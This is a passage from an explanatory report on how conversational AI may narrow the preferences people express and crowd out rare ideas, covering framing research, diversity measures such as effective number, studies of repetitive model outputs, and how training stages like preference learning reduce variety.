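# How conversational AI can shape the preferences people express and crowd out unusual ideas, and how to test for it and prevent it

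## What it means for AI to shape what people say they want

Conversational AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people use by exchanging messages with it or by accepting the wording it suggests while they type. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model writes an answer by predicting one token after another. Developers also train it to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters prefer. Even so, prediction remains the main influence on its output, according to Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review of research across linguistics, psychology and computer science. Because prediction favours likely continuations, they expect common phrasings and opinions to appear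 more readily than rare ones.

An expressed preference is what a person says, writes or chooses when asked what they want. Conversational AI can contribute to these preferences during ordinary tasks. Someone asks it for a better version of a letter, or asks whether to take a job. Someone else tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to book a hotel. A resident uses a chatbot to answer the city's consultation on a new bus route, and the city uses another to summarise the replies. Each case leaves a record of a preference, but software supplied some of the wording, the reasons or the choice itself. It is hard to establish whether AI changed the preference, partly because the person may not have had a fixed one beforehand.

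### Expressed and held preferences

Suppose the resident mildly opposes the bus route, asks a chatbot to tidy up her reply, and sends a version that supports the route with reservations. She may have skimmed the draft, in which case her view hasn't changed and the record is wrong. The draft's arguments may have convinced her. Or she may have had no settled view until she read it. The city receives the same text in all three cases. Asking her again a week later, without the chatbot, would help distinguish careless acceptance from a real change of mind.

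Social scientists studied the gap between stated and held views long before chatbots. The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran distinguishes a public preference, which a person conveys to others, from a private preference, which the person would express without social pressure. He uses the term preference falsification for choosing to convey something other than what one privately wants. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* takes this definition from Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A person who falsifies a preference gains approval but feels resentment and humiliation. The more people publicly support a view, the more approval a person gains by pretending to share it, so one person's pretence adds to the pressure on the next.

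The preferences people express can differ sharply from the ones they hold. If all ten members of a committee want a reform, but each will speak up only after one other person has, nobody speaks. Public support is then zero and private support is ten, though a single outspoken colleague would bring public support to ten as well. Kuran used thresholds of this kind to explain why the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone.

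The resident who skimmed her draft has not falsified anything in this sense, since no one pressured her. Secret ballots and anonymous surveys reduce social pressure, but they don't stop people from sending misleading drafts they have only skimmed.

People can also keep quiet. Those who sense that they are outnumbered say less, which makes their view look even rarer and leads others who share it to fall silent too. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the spiral of silence. AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence* traces the theory to a puzzle in the 1965 West German election. The two main parties stayed level in voting intentions, but expectations about who would win swung sharply. Noelle-Neumann attributed the swing to a change in how people perceived the climate of opinion.

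People are usually only slightly more likely to voice an opinion when they think others share it. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), a meta-analysis of 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants, found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people perceived for their opinion and whether they expressed it, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in speaking out. The correlation was no weaker online. It was highest, at 0.34, in conversations with family, friends or neighbours about issues that affect people's own lives.

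Conversational AI could affect this process by changing what seems normal to say. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati conjectured to Grimmett that someone who never uses a chatbot may still feel pressure to sound like the many people who do. The meta-analysis makes the idea plausible, but its studies concern perceived support for political opinions and do not show that AI-influenced prose silences anyone.

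### Preferences that form while someone is asking

Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) and concluded that people often construct a preference while answering a question. For many decisions, then, we can't assume, as we have so far, that a private preference already exists and that the only question is whether people express it accurately.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes the best-known demonstration, in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 are alive after five years. For radiation therapy, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. A second group read the same figures stated as deaths, so they saw that 10 of 100 people die during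 surgery or its aftermath and none die during radiation therapy. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. Radiation's advantage evidently seems larger when it is described as cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero than as raising survival from 90% to 100%.

McNeil and colleagues ran the original experiment, published as *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They put the choice to 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians, and the wording influenced all three groups, including the physicians despite their expertise. Respondents also found surgery more attractive when the descriptions named the treatments.

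The preferences people express depend on the form of the answer as well as the wording of the question. In one experiment that Slovic describes, respondents compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of the choices implied by their answers favoured the programme that saved more lives. Filling in a number makes people weigh lives against money, while choosing pushes them toward the attribute they consider most important, which also makes the choice easy to justify.

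People sometimes choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Economists suspected that these reversals were an artefact of the experiments, so they added incentives, controlled for the order of questions and had economists run the sessions, in case psychologists were influencing how people behaved. The reversals persisted, and disappeared only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Few people answering a consultation or asking a chatbot about a career face these conditions.

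This does not mean that people form every preference in the moment. Slovic limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgery and environmental policy. *Preference construction and preference stability*, part of a later dispute over how widely the idea applies, argues that stable preferences are compatible with construction. Someone who has drunk tea for thirty years will probably not switch to coffee because of a well-phrased sentence, but their opinion on a zoning code may depend heavily on who explains it first.

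Responding to a frame, as people do in these experiments, can be rational. Sher and McKenzie (2008), in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, point out that speakers do not pick their wording at random, so the wording carries information. As an invented example, suppose doctors who favour an operation quote its survival rate 80% of the time, doctors with doubts do so 50% of the time, and both otherwise quote the death rate. A patient who initially thinks the two kinds of doctor are equally common, and hears the survival rate, should put the chance that this doctor favours the operation at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If the doctor quotes the death rate instead, the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. Sher and McKenzie consider the evidence strong for descriptions of a single option and less clear for choices between a sure thing and a gamble.

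That defence depends on the frame reflecting something the speaker knows. A chatbot's wording may reflect the facts of the case, but it may equally come from a common phrase in its training text or the way the user put the question. A user who reads the wording as a hint from a knowledgeable adviser could be misled, even if that inference is reasonable.

No way of asking people what they want is neutral. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation", and that applies to a paper questionnaire as much as to an AI interviewer. A study of AI influence therefore cannot compare the answers people give with AI against preferences that no questioning has affected. Its comparison baseline, the level of change or similarity to expect without the AI, has to come from some other way of asking. Slovic quotes an earlier paper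 on valuing environmental goods, which argues that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". People who design AI interviewers likewise help to form the preferences they ask about.

### Shift, convergence and the loss of rare ideas

Influence on a group can take several forms, and a test for one can miss the others. Suppose five people rate a policy 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale of 1 to 10, and then each talks to an assistant.

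| | Ratings | Average | Average gap between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Shift only | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Convergence only | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Both at once | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 2 |

A shift means that people's ratings move in the same direction. If all five people raise their ratings by one point, the policy becomes more popular, but they disagree as much as before. Convergence means that people's ratings become more alike. In the third row, the gaps between ratings have halved but the average has not changed, so a pollster who reported only the average would see no effect. In the last row, everyone has moved halfway toward a rating of 7, as might happen if the assistant consistently argued for that rating and people gave its view the same weight as their own.

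Ratings cannot show the loss of a rare idea, because they record scores rather than ideas. Suppose the bus consultation receives 100 replies. Forty-nine people ask for more frequent buses, 49 ask for lower fares, and two propose letting passengers ride on school buses that stand idle at midday. Those two then accept more familiar suggestions from a chatbot, so one asks for more frequent buses and the other for lower fares. The chance that two randomly chosen residents want different things falls by only about two percentage points. If the two had rated the current service at 1 while everyone else averaged 5, and they now rate it at 5 as well, the overall average rises from 4.92 to 5. Both measures barely change, even though the city has lost one of its three proposals.

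Rare ideas are also easy to miss when they are present. If 2% of the replies to a very large consultation contain an idea, an analyst who reads 50 replies chosen at random has about a 36% chance of missing it. A study can therefore report that an idea has disappeared when it was only missing from the sample.

In this report, a nonconforming view is one that few people in the relevant group hold, which includes new views. The same proposal can be common among bus drivers but unheard of among planners, so whether it is nonconforming depends on the group. Homogenisation is the convergence of views across a whole population, in which rare ideas become rarer or disappear.

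### Why nonconforming views matter, and when agreement is good

The classic defence of unusual views is the third chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), on individuality. Mill argued that because people are fallible, some of them need to try different ways of living to show in practice what each is worth. Few people originate anything, but those few start the practices that everyone else later takes for granted. Mill also thought that people exercise their judgement when they choose, but not when they do something merely because others do it. This argument applies even when the customary choice is the right one.

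In the same chapter, Mill complains that people increasingly read, hear and see the same things, and he partly blames schooling, trade and better communications. People's tastes and opinions could be growing more alike even without chatbots, which is one more reason to insist on a baseline. Mill's main target was pressure from law and public opinion. Suggestions that users can delete are much weaker, but the point about unexercised judgement still holds if they rarely delete them.

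Psychologists have since tested how a dissenting minority affects a group. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were confederates instructed to call the slides green. When the confederates did so every time, the other participants said "green" in about 8% of their answers. When the confederates were inconsistent, the figure was about 1%. Charlan Nemeth later studied how a minority changes the way people think, rather than whether it wins them over. Nemeth argued that people who face a majority tend to concentrate on its position, while people who face a persistent minority consider more alternatives and sometimes find correct answers that neither side had proposed, so a dissenter can be useful even when wrong. These experiments used colour slides and laboratory puzzles, so they support a mechanism but give little indication of how large its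 effect would be in a real policy consultation.

Sourati and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They cite research linking varied perspectives to better problem-solving in groups, and worry that shared AI systems may keep that variety from emerging. The research they cite doesn't show that AI has made groups less varied, so that claim needs separate tests.

One objection is that people often agree because they have learned something. If five residents guess how many passengers a bus route carries and then see the ticket counts, their answers will converge, and nobody should want the original spread back. Many views are rare because people tried them and found them inadequate. Even Mill, in the second chapter of On Liberty, expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improves. Changing what people want can also be legitimate. Kanwal and Tran give moral and civic education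 and public-health work against smoking as examples of institutions shaping preferences openly and with wide approval.

The objection is sound, so convergence alone doesn't prove harm. Ratings of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 could come from five people who read the same accurate report, or from five people who each accepted the first draft they were shown. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to find out what information people received, whether they would give the same answer without the assistant, and what happened to the ideas that dropped out.

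## Measuring how varied a model's answers are

Before testing whether a chatbot narrows what people ask for, an investigator can check how varied the chatbot's own ideas are. Suppose a thousand residents each ask it how to improve the local buses. If it suggests more frequent services to nearly everyone and never mentions using idle school buses, residents who follow its advice will send the city similar replies. But some residents may ignore the advice, so a narrow range of answers is a reason to test users, and is weak evidence by itself of how the chatbot affects them.

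### The procedure

The investigator first chooses open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers. Examples include asking how to improve the buses, or asking for a metaphor or an unusual use for a brick. Similar answers to factual questions are no cause for concern, since models ought to agree about facts such as the boiling point of water.

The investigator next asks a model each question many times, in a fresh conversation each time. The answers vary because the software picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Investigators can't always control this setting. A temperature of zero should remove most of the variation, but when Parikh (2026) requested it from 105 models through a commercial service for *The One-Word Census*, the answers from 47 of them varied as much as before.

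Sampling one model many times shows how much it repeats itself, and sampling several models also shows how similar their answers are to each other. If everyone in a city uses the same chatbot, the variety of answers they get depends on how much that chatbot repeats itself. Similarity between models indicates whether residents would get more variety by using different chatbots.

The investigator then groups the answers by idea, so that "run more buses" and "increase service frequency" count as the same idea. People can do this by hand for a few hundred answers, but larger studies use software, often another language model. Finally, the investigator computes a measure of variety and compares it with a baseline, such as the variety in people's answers to the same question.

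### Similarity scores and effective numbers

Many studies skip the grouping and compare the texts directly, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that a program assigns to a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Averaging the cosine over every pair of answers, which means 1,225 pairs for fifty answers, gives the average pairwise similarity. Some studies instead report distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a higher figure means more variety.

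Embeddings make it possible to compare millions of answers with little compute, but the scores are hard to interpret. An average similarity of 0.8 doesn't show how many ideas the answers contain, and two answers can score highly because they share a topic, a length or a tone.

Once someone has grouped the answers, Shannon entropy gives a more readable result. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that express idea *i*, the entropy is

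*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The entropy, *H*, is zero when every answer expresses the same idea and highest when all the ideas are equally common. Its exponential, *e*ᴴ, is the effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would have the same entropy. Suppose 80% of answers suggest more frequent buses, 10% lower fares and 10% new routes. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.64, so the effective number is *e* to the power 0.64, or about 1.9. With equal shares, it would be 3. Ecologists use the same measure for the diversity of species. Doubling the effective number means twice as much variety, which isn't generally true of doubling the entropy.

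| Shares of the ideas | Number of ideas | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 3 | 1.9 |
| One third each | 3 | 3.0 |
| 50%, 50% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 88%, and twelve ideas with 1% each | 13 | 1.9 |

The last row has almost the same effective number as the first, although it contains ten more ideas. Anyone concerned about unusual views therefore also needs the share of the most common idea and a list of the rare ones. In the earlier bus consultation, where two of 100 residents proposed using school buses, losing that proposal lowers the effective number only from 2.18 to 2.

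### The Artificial Hivemind and its reanalysis

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and one another comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions that users had asked chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had 25 models answer each 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their most striking example, a request for a metaphor involving time, they described the 1,250 answers as forming two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

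Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time experiment with 15 mostly newer models. A language model labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers containing several images. Many rarer images also appeared, including fires, trains, glaciers and candles. The team also labelled 2,150 answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, which came from a partly different set of models. The river appeared in 90.2% of these and weaving in only 3.3%, so the second cluster barely exists in that set.

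Even after this correction, the models' answers vary little. The effective number of images in the 750 answers was 6.23, but 132 of those answers offered several metaphors for time instead of one, and five models produced most of these. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river and the effective number was 1.86.

The more serious objection is that the baseline makes answers to the same question look too alike. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for pairs of answers to different questions, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Such pairs have a median similarity of about 0.11, and any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. In a caption in the October 2026 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that these pairs are not a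 matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm separated the ideas. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. But Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of same-question pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison.

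The reanalysis also finds a heavy concentration on rivers, and it reproduces the basic measurement of repetition within a model, with an average of 0.805. It rejects the two-cluster description and the practice of treating 0.8 as a sign of identical ideas. It also disputes the original conclusion that the problem must be fixed in training, because rewording the prompt raised measured variety.

Neither study can establish that models are less varied than people. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to their questions. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small pilot, but discarded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and if 80% of people would do so today, the models' answers would match theirs.

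### People as the baseline

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 22 models and to 102 people recruited online. One test asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Another asks for a chain of words, each the first that comes to mind after the previous one. The third asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The statistical comparison used only seven of the models, each from a different developer, in case related models resembled one another. The figures below are average distances, so higher means more varied.

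| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chains of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Taken one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as people's, slightly more so on two tests and slightly less so on the third. A user who sees a single good answer cannot tell that other models give much the same one. Some of the human participants might have used chatbots themselves, so the researchers also compared them with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots became common. The earlier group's answers were more varied on one test and less varied on the other two, so there was no sign that AI use had distorted the baseline. The journal *PNAS Nexus* later published the work as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

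Parikh reached a similar result without using embeddings. He asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each, and counted exact matches. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In an older study that asked people to list trees, 31% named oak first. Across the 20 categories that the two studies shared, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Full human figures were available for 14 of these categories. Counting one vote per model in those 14, Parikh found that the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

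As Parikh points out, this is not a matched experiment. The people listed as many examples as they could, and only the first one counted. They were also American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader population would probably have given more varied answers. People who share a situation can also give less varied answers than models, as they clearly did in one category. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

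The right comparison also depends on how people use the models. For answers to the same prompts, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.857 within the same model, 0.750 between different models, and 0.657 between different people. People usually hear from many other people but consult one chatbot, so the first figure applies to a town where everyone uses the same chatbot. The second applies if residents use different chatbots, which would recover about half of the missing variety. Of the 13 languages in the study, Basque was the only one in which people's answers were more alike than the models', so an auditor can't assume that a result in one language holds in another.

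Simulating people with a model is faster than recruiting them, but a simulated baseline would make a repetitive model look normal. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) gave models the backgrounds of human writers and collected metaphors from both. The metaphors from every simulated group were less varied than those from every human group, including the people who had used AI to help them think of ideas. Having the simulated writers work in their supposed native languages narrowed the gap but did not close it.

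### Web search as the baseline, and changes over time

Search results are another reasonable baseline, because people looking for information would often otherwise have used a search engine. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison, which the University of Copenhagen publicised in September 2026 in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge*. The researchers gave each of 27 language models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Falklands War and K-pop. Software split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped two claims together when each implied the other. The researchers then computed the effective number of claims for each topic.

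Sample size is a difficulty here, because a sample misses more of the rare claims when the source is more varied. Giving every model the same number of prompts therefore flatters the repetitive ones. Wright and colleagues dealt with this by estimating each sample's coverage, the share of a model's output that consists of claims already in the sample:

coverage = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)]

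Here *n* is the number of claims collected, *f*₁ the number of distinct claims that appear once, and *f*₂ the number that appear twice. If 100 claims are collected, and 10 distinct claims appear once and 5 appear twice, coverage is about 90%, so the next claim has about a 10% chance of being new. The researchers trimmed the models' samples to the same coverage before comparing them.

Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 had the widest range of the models, averaging an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic. Up to 40 web pages from a Google search contained 3,110, which is 18.7% more. The university's press release called GPT-5 18.7% less varied, but the correct figure is about 16%. The true gap may be larger because the search results had lower coverage than the models' samples. Models made more varied claims with retrieved web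 pages than without them, and small models made more varied claims than large ones.

The claims also drew on sources unevenly. For five of the eight countries checked against Wikipedia, the models' claims matched the English pages significantly better than the pages in the local language. The local-language pages were not a significantly better match for any country.

These results show that chatbots don't have to become narrower as they improve, but the results don't cover the models released in 2026. The measure also counts a false claim the same as a true one, so a model could score higher by making more mistakes. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, and someone who would have read only the first search result may well learn about a wider range of claims from a chatbot.

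Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found an apparently opposite trend. They measured the distance between models from different companies, using 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the test of unusual uses for objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 questions from the Artificial Hivemind study, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

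Both trends can be real, because one concerns the range of each model's answers and the other concerns the overlap between models. If two chatbots each suggest three ways to improve the buses, with none in common, their users hear six ideas in total. If the next versions both suggest the same four, each chatbot has become more varied, but their users hear only four ideas. The two studies also differed in material, with one using factual claims and the other mostly creative tasks. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they could not check whether individual models had become more or less repetitive. Parikh, using one-word answers, found no overall trend across releases after separating small models from large ones. A claim that AI is becoming more or less uniform is unclear unless it specifies whether the range within models or the overlap between them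 changed.

### Errors to look for in an audit

Without a baseline, an ordinary degree of similarity between answers can look alarming. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each question and found that, on average, about eight different models had written them. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight lies between the two, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for 25 independent human writers. A useful baseline has to use the same questions, similar instructions and answers of similar length.

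A single example can also mislead, because variety depends on the question. Time was among the least varied of the 12 metaphor topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and the least varied by the original study's similarity measure. The one-word answers differed just as much by question. The Sahara made up 99% of the answers when the question asked for a desert, but honesty made up only 23% when it asked for a virtue, and the median share for the most common answer was 58%. An auditor should ask whether the researchers fixed their list of questions before seeing any answers, and should look at the results for every question.

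Style is easily mistaken for content, particularly in studies that rely on embeddings. In a pilot by Parikh, an embedding measure rated the model Ernie 4.5 as having the most unusual content. Its answers were only longer and formatted differently, and when it had to reply in one word, it was in the more conventional half of the models. Wenger and Kenett noticed that their models at first gave longer answers than people did, so they changed the instructions and also ran a comparison using only one-word answers. The gap between models and people shrank from 0.28 to 0.14 but did not disappear.

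Surface differences can hide repetition, too. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared six models' feedback on essays with feedback written by people. The models' comments were 27% to 50% more similar to one another than the human comments were, and 48% to 59% more similar after the researchers masked superficial variation. Sorting the comments by purpose made the difference easier to interpret, because it showed that 56% of the models' comments were corrections, compared with 25% of the human ones.

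## Finding out why training favours common and older views

Developers train a conversational model in stages, and it can lose variety at any of them. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Preference learning then adjusts it toward answers that raters preferred. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems.

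A chatbot might never suggest opening idle school buses to passengers for several reasons. The idea may have been absent from its training text, or raters may have passed over it for something more familiar. Preference learning may also have turned a slightly less popular answer into one that almost never appears. Newer text would help only if the idea was absent, so an investigator should find the cause before anyone chooses a remedy.

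### Comparing versions from before and after each stage

The most direct test is to give the same questions, with the same settings, to versions of the model saved before and after each training stage. Outsiders can do this only when the developer releases those versions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used Olmo 3, a model family whose developer does release them. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories, and measured the average embedding distance between answers. Two of the model lines they followed, Think (which reasons in writing before answering) and Instruct (which answers directly), went through all three later stages.

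| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Preference learning | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The two lines end in nearly the same place but lose variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the training data. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million answers by only two other models, while the Instruct model's examples came from more sources. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost variety. Instruct then recovered some of it, leaving a 38% loss.

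Reports on other models disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference learning reduced it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites another in which the problem grew at every stage after pre-training. Given the Olmo results, all of these reports could be right about the models they examined, and an auditor can't assume that a finding about one model holds for another.

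Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, and losing those does no harm, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing, but less than 10% remained on one coding test. For stories, which have no correct answer, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. On a set of conversations about contested values, the Think model lost 78% of its variety. Its answers still often contradicted one another, so the embedding measure may overstate how many viewpoints disappeared.

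If a developer releases only the finished model, an investigator can still compare what the model produces with what it can describe. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to roll a die 600 times. It rolled a four 297 times and never rolled a one. When they asked for several rolls at once, each with its probability, the results were close to even. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this mismatch to the training that follows pre-training. If a chatbot never suggests the school-bus idea unprompted, but includes it when asked for ten proposals with probabilities, the model can still produce the idea and a later stage of training has probably made it rare. If the idea is missing from the list too, any stage could be responsible.

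The same test helps show how permanent the loss is. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix it alone, but the change they tried was switching off the Think models' written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues instead asked Tulu 3, another openly released model family, for several answers with probabilities. With ordinary prompts, its variety score fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference learning. Asking for several answers raised the score to about 15%, two thirds of the base model's level.

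### Dates and groups in the training text

A model's training text stops at a cut-off date. If that date was last winter and a neighbouring town first opened its school buses to other passengers in the spring, the training text won't include the scheme. The model can suggest it only if it comes up with the idea independently or finds a report through web search. Someone who doesn't know about the scheme may not ask a question that leads the search to that report.

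A model can also favour older views when opinion changed before the cut-off, because old text stays in the collection. Suppose 30% of what people wrote about free bus travel supported it in each of nine years, and 60% did in each of the next three. If every year contributed the same amount of text, 37.5% of the collection would support free travel. A model that reproduced views in the same proportions as its training text would produce text opposing free travel most of the time, even though most of what people wrote in the last three years supported it.

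Models learn such frequencies. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to list US states with a probability for each, the probabilities roughly matched how often each state appeared in a collection of about 900 million web documents. A separate test is needed to measure how far this pulls models' opinions toward the past. Researchers could ask a base model the questions from a long-running survey and see which year's respondents its answers match best. The General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans since 1972, would suit this.

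Training text also contains more from people who write a lot online, and more English than most other languages. This fits Wright and colleagues' finding that models' claims often matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language pages. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) provide some further evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They gave four small models a demographic profile and a survey question, then calculated the chance that two of a model's answers would match. Dividing this by the chance that two real respondents from the same group would match gives a ratio of 1 when the model's answers are as varied as people's, and 2 when the model has half as many effective choices.

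Three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all three did worse on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, than on two American surveys. Unequal training text could explain the gap. But these models had already been through instruction training, and the international survey also had the sparsest data, so the result doesn't show that pre-training is the cause. Comparing these models with their base models would help to show whether it is.

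### What raters reward

Even if the training text contained every view in fair proportion, raters could still bias a model toward the familiar ones. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected the data that developers use for preference learning to show typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text.

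One test of whether raters favour typical text used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. The measure of typicality was the average probability that a base model assigned to an answer's tokens. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Its odds of doing so rose by 42% for each standard deviation of difference in typicality, or by 47% when typicality was measured with another base model. The result also held across all 28,283 pairs after adjustment for correctness.

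There is strong evidence that raters prefer typical answers, but the reason is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation and tone, and clear prose may be both more probable and more helpful. The measure of typicality also reflects wording more than ideas, so an unusual proposal in plain English can score as highly typical. A better test would ask raters to choose between common and rare proposals written in equally plain prose.

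Using language models instead of people to rate answers may not remove the bias. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes a shift toward this practice. Studies in the survey found that language models favour answers from their own model family, longer answers, and whichever answer comes first. If the rater is from the same family as the model being trained, answers that resemble that model's own have an advantage.

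### How preference learning enlarges a majority

A small preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the finished model, and the reason lies in the mathematics of preference learning. Developers first fit a score *r* to each answer, so that the share *p* of raters who prefer answer *y* to answer *y*′ satisfies

*p* = exp(*r*(*y*)) / [exp(*r*(*y*)) + exp(*r*(*y*′))]

Rearranging this gives *r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An 80/20 split therefore means a score difference of ln 4, or about 1.39.

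Developers then adjust the model to earn high scores without straying too far from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. If *π*₀ stands for the reference model's probabilities and *π* for the new ones, training tries to maximise

Σ *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so *r*(*y*) − *β* ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) must be the same for every answer. It follows that *π*(*y*) is proportional to *π*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*). Putting in the difference in score for two answers gives

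*π*(*y*)/*π*(*y*′) = [*π*₀(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*′)] × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/*β*)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the result as *π*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) *p*^(1/*β*). The result also holds for direct preference optimisation, a common method that skips the separate scoring step. Developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' split to a power between 10 and 100. The table assumes that the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

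| Raters who prefer *y* | Model gives *y* if *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
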